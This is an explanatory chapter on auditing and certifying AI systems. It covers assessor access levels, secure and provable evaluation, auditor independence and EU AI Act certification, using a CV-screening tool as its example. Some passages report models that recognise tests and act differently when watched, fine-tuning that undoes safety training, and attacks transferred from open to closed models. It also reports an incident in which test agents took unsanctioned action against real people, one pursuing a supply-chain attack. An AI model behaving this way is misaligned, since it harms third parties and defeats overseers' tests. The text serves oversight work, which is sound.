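The tests and proofs described so far require different levels of access to the vendor's tool. An assessor can submit 400 pairs of CVs through an ordinary employer's account, but needs the tool's logs to reconstruct a past decision and its weights to prove anything about the region around a CV. If the vendor withholds the logs or the weights, the assessor can support fewer claims.

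### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes the first four kinds of access in the table below. The last row adds interviews because records alone are weak evidence of how people worked.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What it helps to check on the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and see outputs | Disclosure, error rates, robustness to layout and wording |
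| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | How close a decision was to going the other way |
| White-box | Inspect and modify the whole model, including its weights | Proofs of robustness, and stronger searches for inputs that break the tool |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, records and the developer's own test results | Traceability, causes of a gap in error rates, records of consultation |
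| Staff | Interview the people who built and run the system | Consultation and answerability |

One kind of access does not make up for the lack of another. An assessor with the weights can see everything the model computes and still not know what data the vendor trained it on.

### The case against relying on black-box access

A tester can try only a tiny share of a system's possible inputs and has to guess which ones might cause trouble. With white-box access, the assessor can replace some of this guessing with calculation by computing the *gradient*, which shows how much a slight change in each input number would change the score. In the miniature tool from the previous section, the score near the CV at (0.6, 0.2) was 1.5*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ − 0.3. The gradient is therefore (1.5, −0.5), and the quickest way to lower the score is to reduce *x*₁ and raise *x*₂ by a third as much.

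A tester without the weights could estimate the same gradient from three runs by changing one number at a time. For a photograph of a million numbers, this simple method would take about a million runs for every step of the search, while a tester with the weights can get the whole gradient from one pass backwards through the network. Gradients are harder to use on text because words do not change by small amounts. Even so, Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are both closed models, came from a white-box search on an open model.

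White-box access also lets an assessor test the parts of a system separately. If a filter stops harmful requests before they reach a chatbot's model, black-box tests cannot show how the model would respond if the filter failed. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, can reveal abilities that the developer tried to remove. In research that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid language models' safety training. These tests matter most when customers can download or fine-tune the model.

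Some problems are visible only outside the model. For example, researchers discovered child-abuse material in widely used training datasets by examining the datasets.

Casper and colleagues also argue that a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent, whereas an assessor using black-box tests can only fail to find it. If nothing in the screening tool's internal activity were related to a candidate's sex, its scores could not be related to sex either. But an assessor who finds no such relation may have used too weak a method. The three interpretability tools that Karvonen and colleagues tried did not improve predictions of models' behaviour, so the claim about absence is currently the weakest part of the argument.

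*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides concrete evidence about the system itself, works with any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

Black-box access is enough to measure the screening tool's error rates or to see whether the notice appears, but not to support a claim that no hidden text can raise a score or that a chatbot almost never encourages self-harm. Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state what access the auditors had and which methods they used.

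### Protecting secrets on both sides

Developers worry that an assessor could leak their weights or trade secrets. A leak could also harm the public if the model has dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues describe several compromises.

An interface can let the assessor run calculations on the weights without copying them. Such interfaces are hard to design, because some internal results would let someone reconstruct the weights. The developer can also provide a mock model and mock data, so that the assessor can write tests to run later on the real ones. Alternatively, the assessor can work at the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts can penalize disclosure, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees, whom rival companies regularly recruit, may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors.

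Assessors also need to keep their tests secret, because a test loses much of its value once the developer has seen the questions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for secure test environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing the tests. They report a trial of protection for both sides' secrets, involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The trial used secure hardware and OpenMined's PySyft software, but only on small systems that were not in production.

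Unless the law requires an audit, a company can refuse access altogether. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without good reason. For example, if the screening tool's vendor refused to show its logs, the assessor could report that the vendor had failed to demonstrate traceability, instead of leaving the subject out.

### Current practice and levels of assurance

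In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors of leading AI developers mostly had black-box access, rarely for more than a few weeks and sometimes only for days. Some developers updated a model during the assessment, which invalidated earlier results. Others switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling the assessors.

Deeper access was rare, but it did occur. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In one analysis, METR also saw the unredacted version of a safety document, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

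Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. The proposal's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Access and length | Estimated cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions and a few internal documents, for weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment |
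| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal records and interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access and authority to examine anything, for years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
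| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They considered AAL-1 achievable at the time and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought the higher levels might follow in 2027 if developers and others soon invested heavily in the methods. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

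The levels mainly measure confidence in a whole company. An AAL-3 audit of a language model's developer would not show whether a screening tool built on that model treats women fairly. An AAL-1 audit would be expensive for a small vendor, and much of it would be irrelevant to a tool that only scores CVs. The column listing what an audit cannot detect is worth copying at any scale, because readers tend to assume that an auditor who reported no problems would have found any that existed.

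### Checking that the tested model is the deployed model

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users of a language model cannot currently check which model answered them. For example, a service that routes requests might substitute a cheaper model, and users cannot reliably tell from the quality of the answers whether it has.

A *cryptographic hash*, a short string calculated from a file, provides part of the solution. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. If the vendor publishes the hash of the screening tool's weights, an assessor with a copy of the weights can confirm that it is the right one. But an employer who sends CVs to the vendor's servers never sees the weights, so cannot calculate the hash of the model that scores the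 CVs.

Secure hardware can do this for the employer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The developer and the assessor first check a signed statement of which software the environment is running. They then send it the encrypted model and test, so neither has to show the other its secrets. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, test code and test data to the score. When people later use the model in such an environment, the software compares the model's hash with the published one and stops if they differ.

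The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as running the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), and was about 110 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues think that GPUs with secure hardware could reduce the extra cost to about five times. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the original scored 58.9%, so an assessor who tests the compressed version should not attach its result to the original. Users must also trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack some of these secure hardware environments.

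### Proving a score without revealing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids the need to trust a hardware maker. It is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which does not reveal the secret information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use such proofs to show that a score came from a particular model whose weights stay private. For the screening tool, the scheme would work like this:

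1. The vendor converts the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that describe one run of it, and publishes a hash of the weights. This commits the vendor to those weights.
2. The assessor chooses a test, such as 4,000 applications from people with known qualifications. The basic scheme makes the inputs public, so the assessor would need invented CVs or the candidates' consent.
3. The vendor runs the model on each application and generates a proof that weights with the published hash turn this application into this score.
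4. The assessor checks the proofs and calculates the error rates. Alternatively, the vendor combines the proofs into one that reveals only the final result.
5. Later, a regulator or a candidate who has a result from the live tool can challenge the vendor to prove that the same weights produced it.

Choosing individual scores in step 4 lets anyone who knows the candidates' groups and qualifications compare error rates between groups that the assessor did not consider. A combined proof of overall accuracy would hide any difference in those rates.

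Step 5 saves a lot of computation because the vendor can return a score immediately and prove it only if someone asks. Each challenge checks only one result, but challenging results at random gives evidence about the rest. If 5% of the live results came from a different model, 59 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those results, by the same calculation as for robustness tests.

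### What the proofs cost

Producing a proof takes far fewer resources than it did in 2024. The first three rows of the table are from South and colleagues. The last two are from systems published in November 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) introduces one of them, also called Sable, and summarises the performance of the other, Anthropic's FlashProve.

| Model | Parameters | Proving time or speed | Keeps the weights secret? |
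|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds per image | Yes |
| Image generator | 1.1 million | 142 seconds per image | Yes |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with FlashProve | 401 billion | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

In South and colleagues' scheme, proving time depends on how many operations a model performs, so a proof for nanoGPT took about 20 times as long as one for an image generator with four times as many parameters. At nanoGPT's speed, one machine would need 129 days to prove a one-token verdict on each of 4,000 applications. With the small image classifier, it would need less than four hours for 4,000 proofs.

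Sable can prove 4,096 tokens from a far larger model for about 6.4 cents, so 4,000 applications of that length would cost about $256. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model without a proof. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. The added time and expense are manageable for an assessment or occasional challenges, but would be hard to justify for every answer from a popular chatbot.

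The two new systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, but repeated proofs would gradually reveal secret weights, so Solberg intends it for auditors and for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only the single token that follows a passage of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply to a looser standard.

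Lighter checks add much less computing time. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that adds less than 1% to the time it takes to run LLaMA 2 and resists tailored attacks better than earlier methods. This is useful but weaker than a proof that the whole calculation was correct.

Proof systems generally work with whole numbers, while language models normally use rounded decimals, so the developer has to convert the model, which can change its behaviour. Sable's converted version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of positions. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) warns that a commitment to a converted model cannot certify that the model behaves like the original. An assessor should test the converted version and check that customers receive the same one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes to avoid the conversion by proving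 that each step of the ordinary model stays within stated rounding limits, and by spot-checking the steps.

A proof about the weights does not cover the rest of the tool. The vendor could change the cut-off, the instructions to the model or the software that reads CVs without altering the hash. The assessor should record all three with the weights and repeat the comparison of test and live scores described in the section on robustness. A proof also does not improve the test itself, so an error rate measured against a biased benchmark is misleading even if the vendor has proved it.

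### Who pays, who chooses the tests and who may publish

An assessor with full access may still hesitate to report bad news. Companies and philanthropists fund most assessments of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough because the auditor may still fear losing future work or access. They cite the collapse of the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

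Other professions consider an audit firm's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Firms that audit only frontier developers would find it hard to stay below that threshold, since even six clients paying equal fees would each provide almost 17%. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or business customers could pay for the audits instead. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate results because they pay for some of the harm. Brundage and colleagues recommend more research before choosing a payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

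They also want auditors to choose the measures and the success criteria. Suppose the screening tool's vendor asks an assessor to confirm that its impact ratio is above 0.80. The assessor may do this competently without ever measuring the error rates among qualified candidates. Auditors need freedom to pursue problems they discover, but they should register the main tests and thresholds in advance so that neither side can adjust them to fit the results. The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections should be recorded.

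Developers usually negotiate confidential contracts that govern what assessors may publish. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report may contain trade secrets, reusable test questions or dangerous biological information. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company would publish a summary that includes the scope, level of assurance and conclusions, and the auditor would attest that the summary is fair. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, also calls for disclosure of conflicts of interest and of limits on access and publication.

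Researchers who test a system without the developer's invitation have more freedom, but may breach its terms of use. An assessor who submits invented CVs to the screening tool could lose their account or be sued. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a legal *safe harbour* for good-faith research that follows established practice. Without one, researchers who are financially independent of the vendor may have the least legal protection.

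### Models that recognise a test

Some current models detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. This makes test results weaker evidence of how a system will behave in use, because the calculations in the section on robustness assume that it behaves the same way in both settings. Proving that the tested and deployed models have the same weights does not help, since the same model can behave differently in each setting.

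An assessor can start by reporting results separately for runs in which the model mentions being tested and runs in which it does not. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of 100 runs, and that run is among the 40 in which it does not mention being tested. The overall failure rate is 1%, but the rate in those 40 runs is 2.5%. The higher figure is only a rough guide, because it rests on a single failure and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

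Assessors also try to make tests more realistic by using ordinary requests, genuine documents and the tools the model would have in use. Realism can be dangerous when the model can act. According to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report*, a routine test of hacking abilities in July 2026 gave AI agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Some of the agents then took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) examined why one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on. Simulated websites and accounts are safer, but a model may more easily recognise them as a test.

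Data from live use avoid much of this problem, because the assessor examines what the system did for real users. For the screening tool, the assessor could take a random sample of last month's decisions, with privacy safeguards, and compare selection rates and scores with those in the test. A large difference would need an explanation, such as a change in who applies. The vendor's records would not show which rejected candidates were qualified, so experienced recruiters would have to judge a sample of the applications without seeing the tool's scores.

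## Issuing a certificate and keeping it valid

Once an assessor has tested the screening tool, a certifier has to turn the results into a statement that employers can rely on. "Certified fair and robust" could describe very different tools, so an employer also needs to know which version the assessor tested, on which candidates and against what limits, and when the results stop applying. The certificate below uses invented figures to show what each entry might contain.

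| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Object | Version 4.2, identified by the hash of its weights, with the cut-off, the model's instructions and the file-reading software used in the tests |
| Intended use | Scoring English-language applications for office and engineering jobs, with a recruiter reviewing everyone above the cut-off |
| Disclosure | 97 of 100 test readers knew that an AI system would score the application (95% interval: 91–99%). Required: at least 90% |
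| Even error rates | The tool rejected 20% of 5,000 qualified men and 21% of 5,000 qualified women, a gap of 1 point (95% interval: −0.6 to 2.6). Limit: 3 points |
| Robustness to rewording | The decision changed for 28 of 400 candidates, or 7% (95% interval: 4.5–9.5%). Limit: 10% |
| Robustness to hidden text | None of 40 listed tricks raised the score. No claim about other tricks |
| Not assessed | Consultation, answerability, and gaps between ethnic groups, for which the test had too few candidates |
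| Expiry | After 12 months, or on any change listed in an annex |

The intervals matter as much as the results. If the assessor had tested 1,000 qualified people of each sex and found the same one-point gap, the interval would have run from about −2.5 to 4.5 points. That test would not have shown that the tool meets the three-point limit, yet a certificate that gave only the gap would look the same for either test.

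The intended use needs the same precision, because the right test depends on it. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that a system that analyses job applications needs a different evaluation from one that checks car bodies for defects. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in instructions, technical documents and sales materials, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A certifier should therefore read the vendor's brochures. If the vendor recommends the tool there for hiring nurses, the certificate in the table does not cover all the advertised uses.

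### What existing schemes attest

IEEE CertifAIEd is a certification programme for ethical qualities such as transparency, accountability, privacy and freedom from algorithmic bias, each with its own criteria. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* sets out the top level of the transparency criteria: six *drivers*, which promote the quality, and three *inhibitors*, which work against it. The drivers include good governance, users' awareness that they are dealing with an AI system, and confidence in how the system behaves. The inhibitors are deceptive or concealed behaviour, fear of liability, and the protection of trade secrets. Looking for inhibitors is sensible because a vendor's legal department can prevent anyone from following even an excellent transparency policy.

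The assessment starts by sorting the system into low, medium or high impact, and more requirements apply at the higher levels. The assessor then checks for critical failings and scores the evidence from 1 to 5. A score of 3 meets the baseline and is usually enough to pass, although riskier elements may need a higher score.

Most of the evidence consists of documents and procedures. For users' awareness, the assessor looks for information supplied before use, a way for users to acknowledge it, an opt-out, and a way to challenge decisions. The list does not include a test of whether users understood the information. The driver for control and feedback includes a requirement to avoid bias and discrimination, but none of its nine items of evidence, which include the names of the organisation's major shareholders, measures bias. The separate criteria for bias may go further, and the evidence for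 the driver on confidence in the system's behaviour does include accuracy figures and logs. But an employer who sees a 4 for transparency learns mainly that the vendor is well organised and well documented.

The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, examines one AI application at a time. It starts with a profile of what the application does, where people will use it and how it is built. The assessment then has four steps:

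1. Analyse the risks to fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.
2. Set objectives for reducing those risks, preferably measurable ones.
3. List the measures taken towards them throughout the application's life.
4. Argue from this evidence that the application meets the objectives, including where they conflict.

The result is a reasoned case about a particular application, which is much closer to what an employer needs than a general score. Its strength depends on the objectives in the second step, because a vendor can set an easy target for error rates and then make a flawless argument that the system meets it.

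ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so a certificate against it describes the vendor's organisation and does not show that any of its products is safe or fair. If the vendor replaces the model in its screening tool, the certificate remains valid because the organisation has not changed, but every measurement in the table above will be out of date.

A certificate for the organisation can still complement one for the tool. In 2018 Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, proposed a "Turing Certification" that would have covered both AI developers and low-risk systems. Cihon and colleagues thought the combination could be especially effective, though Australia had not adopted the proposal when they wrote in 2021. The screening tool's certificate would cover how version 4.2 behaves, and the organisation's certificate would be some evidence that the vendor will handle version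 4.3 carefully.

### Certifying an emotion recogniser

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, used the Fraunhofer catalogue for a full cycle of assessment, repair and reassessment of RIOT, an art installation that shows an interactive film. A webcam records the viewer's face, software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the plot changes accordingly.

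In earlier work, they had found shortcomings in the installation's original software that they could not fix because nobody maintained it any longer. They therefore built a replica with about 1,700 parameters. It classified 54% of the validation images correctly, which seemed tolerable, but further testing revealed a weakness that an assessor would have missed by reading only the accuracy figures. The replica gave its chosen answer a probability of only about 27%, little more than the 25% that each of the four emotions would get if the probability were spread evenly. Its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four answers, which is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

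The training data had a different gap. They carried no labels for sex, race or age, so nobody could check fairness at all. The researchers added another dataset and demographic labels, some of them from software that estimates these traits from a face. They also built a larger network, with over 300,000 parameters, and tested it with these results:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All test images | 68.2% (minimum: 60%) |
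| Women / men | 69.8% / 66.2% |
| Caucasian / Asian / African-American people | nearly 70% / 67% / 62% |
| People aged 70 or over | 45.6% |
| Blurred images | 54.9% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the new model satisfied the catalogue for reliability and fairness. They judged the largest racial gap, 7.85 points, to be acceptable, but the paper gives no numerical limit. They did not fix the low accuracy for older people because they could find no more training data and the installation mainly targets younger visitors. This is defensible for an artwork, and they acknowledge that other uses would require a fix first. A certificate would have to list the age limit and a reasonably sharp camera as conditions, or a buyer could install the same model in a care home, where the low accuracy for older people would affect most residents.

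A model's confidence is a useful measure of reliability only if it matches how often the model is right, a property called *calibration*. The study counts a rise in confidence from 27% to 78.7% as an improvement, but if the confidence and accuracy figures cover the same images, the old model was underconfident and the new one is overconfident by about ten points. A developer could meet a target for high confidence by training a model to report higher confidence without making it more accurate.

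The researchers assessed their own system and did not have time to assess other dimensions that also carried medium risk. The accuracy figures compare the model's answers with labels on photographs, so they do not measure whether a visitor who looks angry actually feels angry. The result also cannot establish legal compliance, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard, the type of European standard that gives providers a legal presumption of conformity. A system could pass every test in the catalogue and still be illegal to use in an office, because the AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

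### The AI Act's conformity assessments

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market. There are two basic procedures, and which one applies depends on the kind of system. Under *internal control*, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration. Under the other procedure, an assessment organisation designated by a member state, called a *notified body*, examines both and issues a certificate.

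| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Most uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | Internal control |
| Biometric uses listed in Annex III, such as emotion recognition | The provider's choice if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to cover the AI Act's requirements |

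The screening tool belongs in the first row, so its vendor can sell it in the EU without any outside assessment, and an employer who wants an independent opinion has to ask for one. This is a poor match for the tool's risks, since rejected candidates can rarely tell that an error has occurred.

The emotion recogniser belongs in the second row. Under the Act, as published on SpringLex, a provider must use a notified body if harmonised standards and common specifications do not exist, or if it has applied a standard only in part. Without those standards and specifications, a self-assessment like that of Autischer and colleagues would not satisfy the law even if it covered all six dimensions.

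For the third row, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's law allows manufacturers that follow harmonised standards to self-assess, they can still do so, provided they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

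Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise this reliance on product law. They argue that the resulting risk classes neglect risks specific to AI, and doubt that several of the procedures suit AI systems. The first problem arises because an AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product around it needs third-party assessment, and legislators often decided whether it did with the product's older hazards in mind. The 2026 amendment removes one odd result of this rule. A product that needs third-party assessment only because it might cause radio interference no longer makes its AI component high-risk.

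The notified bodies also need to understand AI. In 2021, when the Commission was still planning the law, Cihon and colleagues warned that existing bodies lacked the expertise, and that providers might obtain certificates they didn't deserve. The amendment introduces codes that specify which products and AI technologies each body is competent to assess. It also gives bodies already notified under product law 18 months from 27 July 2026 to apply for designation under the AI Act, and lets them assess AI systems in the meantime on certain conditions. This avoids a shortage of assessors, but some of the early ones may have much more expertise in products such as lifts or toys than in AI.

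Little of this binds providers yet. Because standards and national authorities were late, the European Union postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

### When the certificate is untrue, and when it misses the point

Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification can fail. One is *symbol-substance decoupling*, in which the certificate misrepresents what it certifies. Their AI example is ethics washing, in which a company proclaims principles it does not enforce. They also saw a risk in a two-day executive course on implementing AI principles, since a certificate on a CV may suggest more learning than fits into two days. They saw a similar risk in a Danish label for IT security and data ethics, then in development, for which one organisation, funded by certification fees, would set the criteria, review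 the applications and carry out limited audits.

A certificate's reliability depends on the assessor's error rates. Suppose 70% of the hiring tools that apply meet the criteria, and the assessor passes 95% of these but also 10% of the others. Of every 1,000 applicants, 665 good tools and 30 bad ones receive a certificate, so about 4% of certified tools fail the criteria. If a laxer assessor passes 60% of the bad tools, the share rises to 21%, but employers see the same certificate.

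Cihon and colleagues recommend changing applicants' incentives, in addition to continuous assessment by independent assessors who gather their own evidence. Failing should hurt a vendor's business, which requires customers who know what the certificate means and avoid vendors that lose it. The assessment should not be a burden, or good vendors may not apply. These aims conflict to some extent because thorough evidence is expensive to produce.

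Cihon and colleagues trace the other failure, means-ends decoupling (meeting the criteria but missing their purpose), to three mistakes:

- The criteria may not fit the circumstances. A programme might require developers to use a dataset that is good on demographic diversity, and so hold them back when a better one appears.
- The criteria may move the harm elsewhere. A high performance standard may lead developers to use more computing power, and therefore more energy.
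- The criteria may be so rigid that they prevent a better solution.

The emotion recogniser's confidence score is a small example of the same problem, because a model can score higher without becoming more dependable.

The proposed remedies are to fit criteria to the setting, consult many kinds of stakeholder, and rely less on rigid rules and more on changing the applicant's culture so that its staff do the right thing in unforeseen cases. However, an outsider can check a rule such as "the gap must be below three points", even though it may miss part of fairness. A criterion such as "staff take fairness seriously" comes closer to the purpose but is much harder to check, so a programme that adopts it to avoid means-ends decoupling is more likely to issue false certificates. For system properties, it is usually better to keep the measurable rule and revise it when evidence shows that it misses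 its purpose.

### Which changes should void a certificate

Even an accurate certificate becomes outdated. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*, certificates issued by notified bodies under the AI Act last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for Annex I systems, and providers can extend them after a reassessment. A vendor that updates its software every four weeks would release about 52 versions in four years. An expiry date alone is therefore a weak safeguard, and the certificate should also list the changes that suspend all or part of it.

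| Change | Suitable response for the screening tool |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains or replaces the model | Suspend the certificate until the assessor has repeated every test that involves scores |
| An employer moves the cut-off | Repeat the tests of error rates and rewording |
| The vendor redesigns the application page | Repeat the disclosure test |
| An employer uses the tool for nurses | Treat this use as uncertified until the assessor has tested it |
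| Many candidates start writing CVs with AI | Repeat the tests on recent applications |
| Someone publishes a new way to hide text | Try it, and suspend the entry on hidden text if it works |
| The vendor changes its invoicing software | Confirm that the hash and a sample of scores are unchanged |

The changes in the fifth and sixth rows happen outside the tool, so a certifier who watches only for new versions would miss them.

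Repeating every test after each small update would be expensive. If a tool always gives the same application the same decision, the assessor can sometimes compare the old and new versions directly instead. Suppose the assessor runs 2,000 applications from qualified women and 2,000 from qualified men through both versions, and no decision changes. By the 3/*n* rule, the update probably changes fewer than 0.15% of decisions in either group, so the gap can have grown by at most about 0.3 points. The upper limit on the certificate rises from 2.6 points to 2.9, which is still below 3.

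But if the next update passes the same check against the version just before it, the limit rises to 3.2, and the evidence no longer supports the certificate. A long series of small changes could turn the tool into a different one without any single change looking important. The assessor should therefore compare each new version with the one that went through the full tests.

### Substantial modification

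*Article 43* of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, even if only the system's current user goes on using it. A substantial modification is a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

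Extending the screening tool from hiring to dismissals would change its purpose and require a new assessment. Switching to a new model would also require one if the switch was unplanned and affects the tool's compliance. A new colour scheme would not, as long as candidates can still read the notice.

The cases in between are hard because nobody knows whether an update has affected compliance until somebody tests the system, so the provider has to do part of an assessment to find out whether the update requires one. Under internal control, the provider also makes this judgement itself, and it has an incentive to conclude that nothing important has changed.

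Under a special rule for systems that keep learning in use, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. This is reasonable because a system that updates every night could hardly be reassessed after each update. But a plan to "retrain on new data as needed" would cover almost any change. A useful plan would state which data the vendor may use, which tests every new version must pass, and when the vendor must return to the old version. For example, the vendor might retrain each month on the past year's applications and release the new version only if the upper limit on the gap stays below three points.

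An employer that substantially modifies the tool becomes its provider under the Act and takes over the vendor's duty to have it assessed. Under the 2026 amendment, the original vendor must then provide documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Without this help, the employer would have to assess the tool without having seen its training data.

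Older systems also have an exemption. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change brings the full set of obligations. The exemption spares vendors from reassessing every old product at once, but it also gives them a reason to leave a mediocre tool alone. A vendor that discovers a gap in error rates in 2028 may find that fixing it properly requires a conformity assessment, while ignoring it carries no penalty under these rules.

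### Replacing the one-off verdict

*Dynamic certification* would treat a certificate as a status that new evidence can change. The vendor would put each release through an agreed set of tests, an assessor would monitor the tool in use, and rules fixed in advance would determine when the certificate is suspended. Employers would check the current status in a public register, because a PDF on the vendor's website does not update itself when the status changes.

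The AI Act places a related duty on providers of high-risk systems, called *post-market monitoring*. They must collect and review experience from use to find out whether anything needs correcting. This duty differs in that the provider does the monitoring itself, and bad results do not automatically suspend anything. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

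Some of the tools for keeping a certificate valid can be built into the certified system. Malta's government launched a voluntary programme in 2020 that certifies an AI system for a particular use. In most cases the system must have a "harness", which controls what happens when it fails in specified ways, and a "forensic node", which logs its activity and is physically located in Malta. An assessor could use this log to keep checking the system after certification. When Cihon and colleagues described the programme in 2021, nobody had yet applied, so it provides little evidence about how well these features work.

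Monitoring has statistical limits of its own. Suppose the assessor checks the tool's error rates every month and suspends the certificate whenever the gap departs from its certified value by more than chance would produce 5% of the time. A tool that never changed would still have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, because

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46.

To bring this down to about 5%, each monthly check must use a limit that chance would exceed only 0.4% of the time, which makes real problems harder to detect. With 500 qualified women and 500 qualified men a month, the standard error of the gap is about 2.6 points, so the gap must move by about 7.5 points to trigger an alarm. A jump from one point to six would usually go unnoticed in a single month. Checking four months of data together would catch it about four times in five.

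Even these samples require a lot of work. If half of all applicants are qualified, experienced recruiters would have to judge about 2,000 applications a month to identify 1,000 qualified candidates. It would take less work to monitor signals that don't require recruiters' judgement, such as selection rates, the distribution of scores and the number of complaints, and to order a full test when one of them changes. A problem can occur without changing these signals, so the assessor should also run the full test at fixed intervals.

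The criteria need updating as well as the tool. IEEE acknowledges that its transparency certification may become less effective as technology, law and culture change, and may drift from current practice if it isn't updated. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a body of experts regularly review a programme's criteria, with a budget for research, and that the programme end automatically if nobody updates the criteria. For example, a tool could still easily pass a robustness test written before candidates began hiding instructions to language models in their CVs, but an employer would no longer learn much from the result.

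A suspension also leaves open what happens to people the tool has already assessed. If monitoring takes four months to detect a fault, the tool may have wrongly rejected hundreds of candidates by then. The certificate's terms can require the vendor to keep its logs, rescore those applications with a corrected version, and tell employers which decisions would have been different.

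## Comparing systems on verified properties

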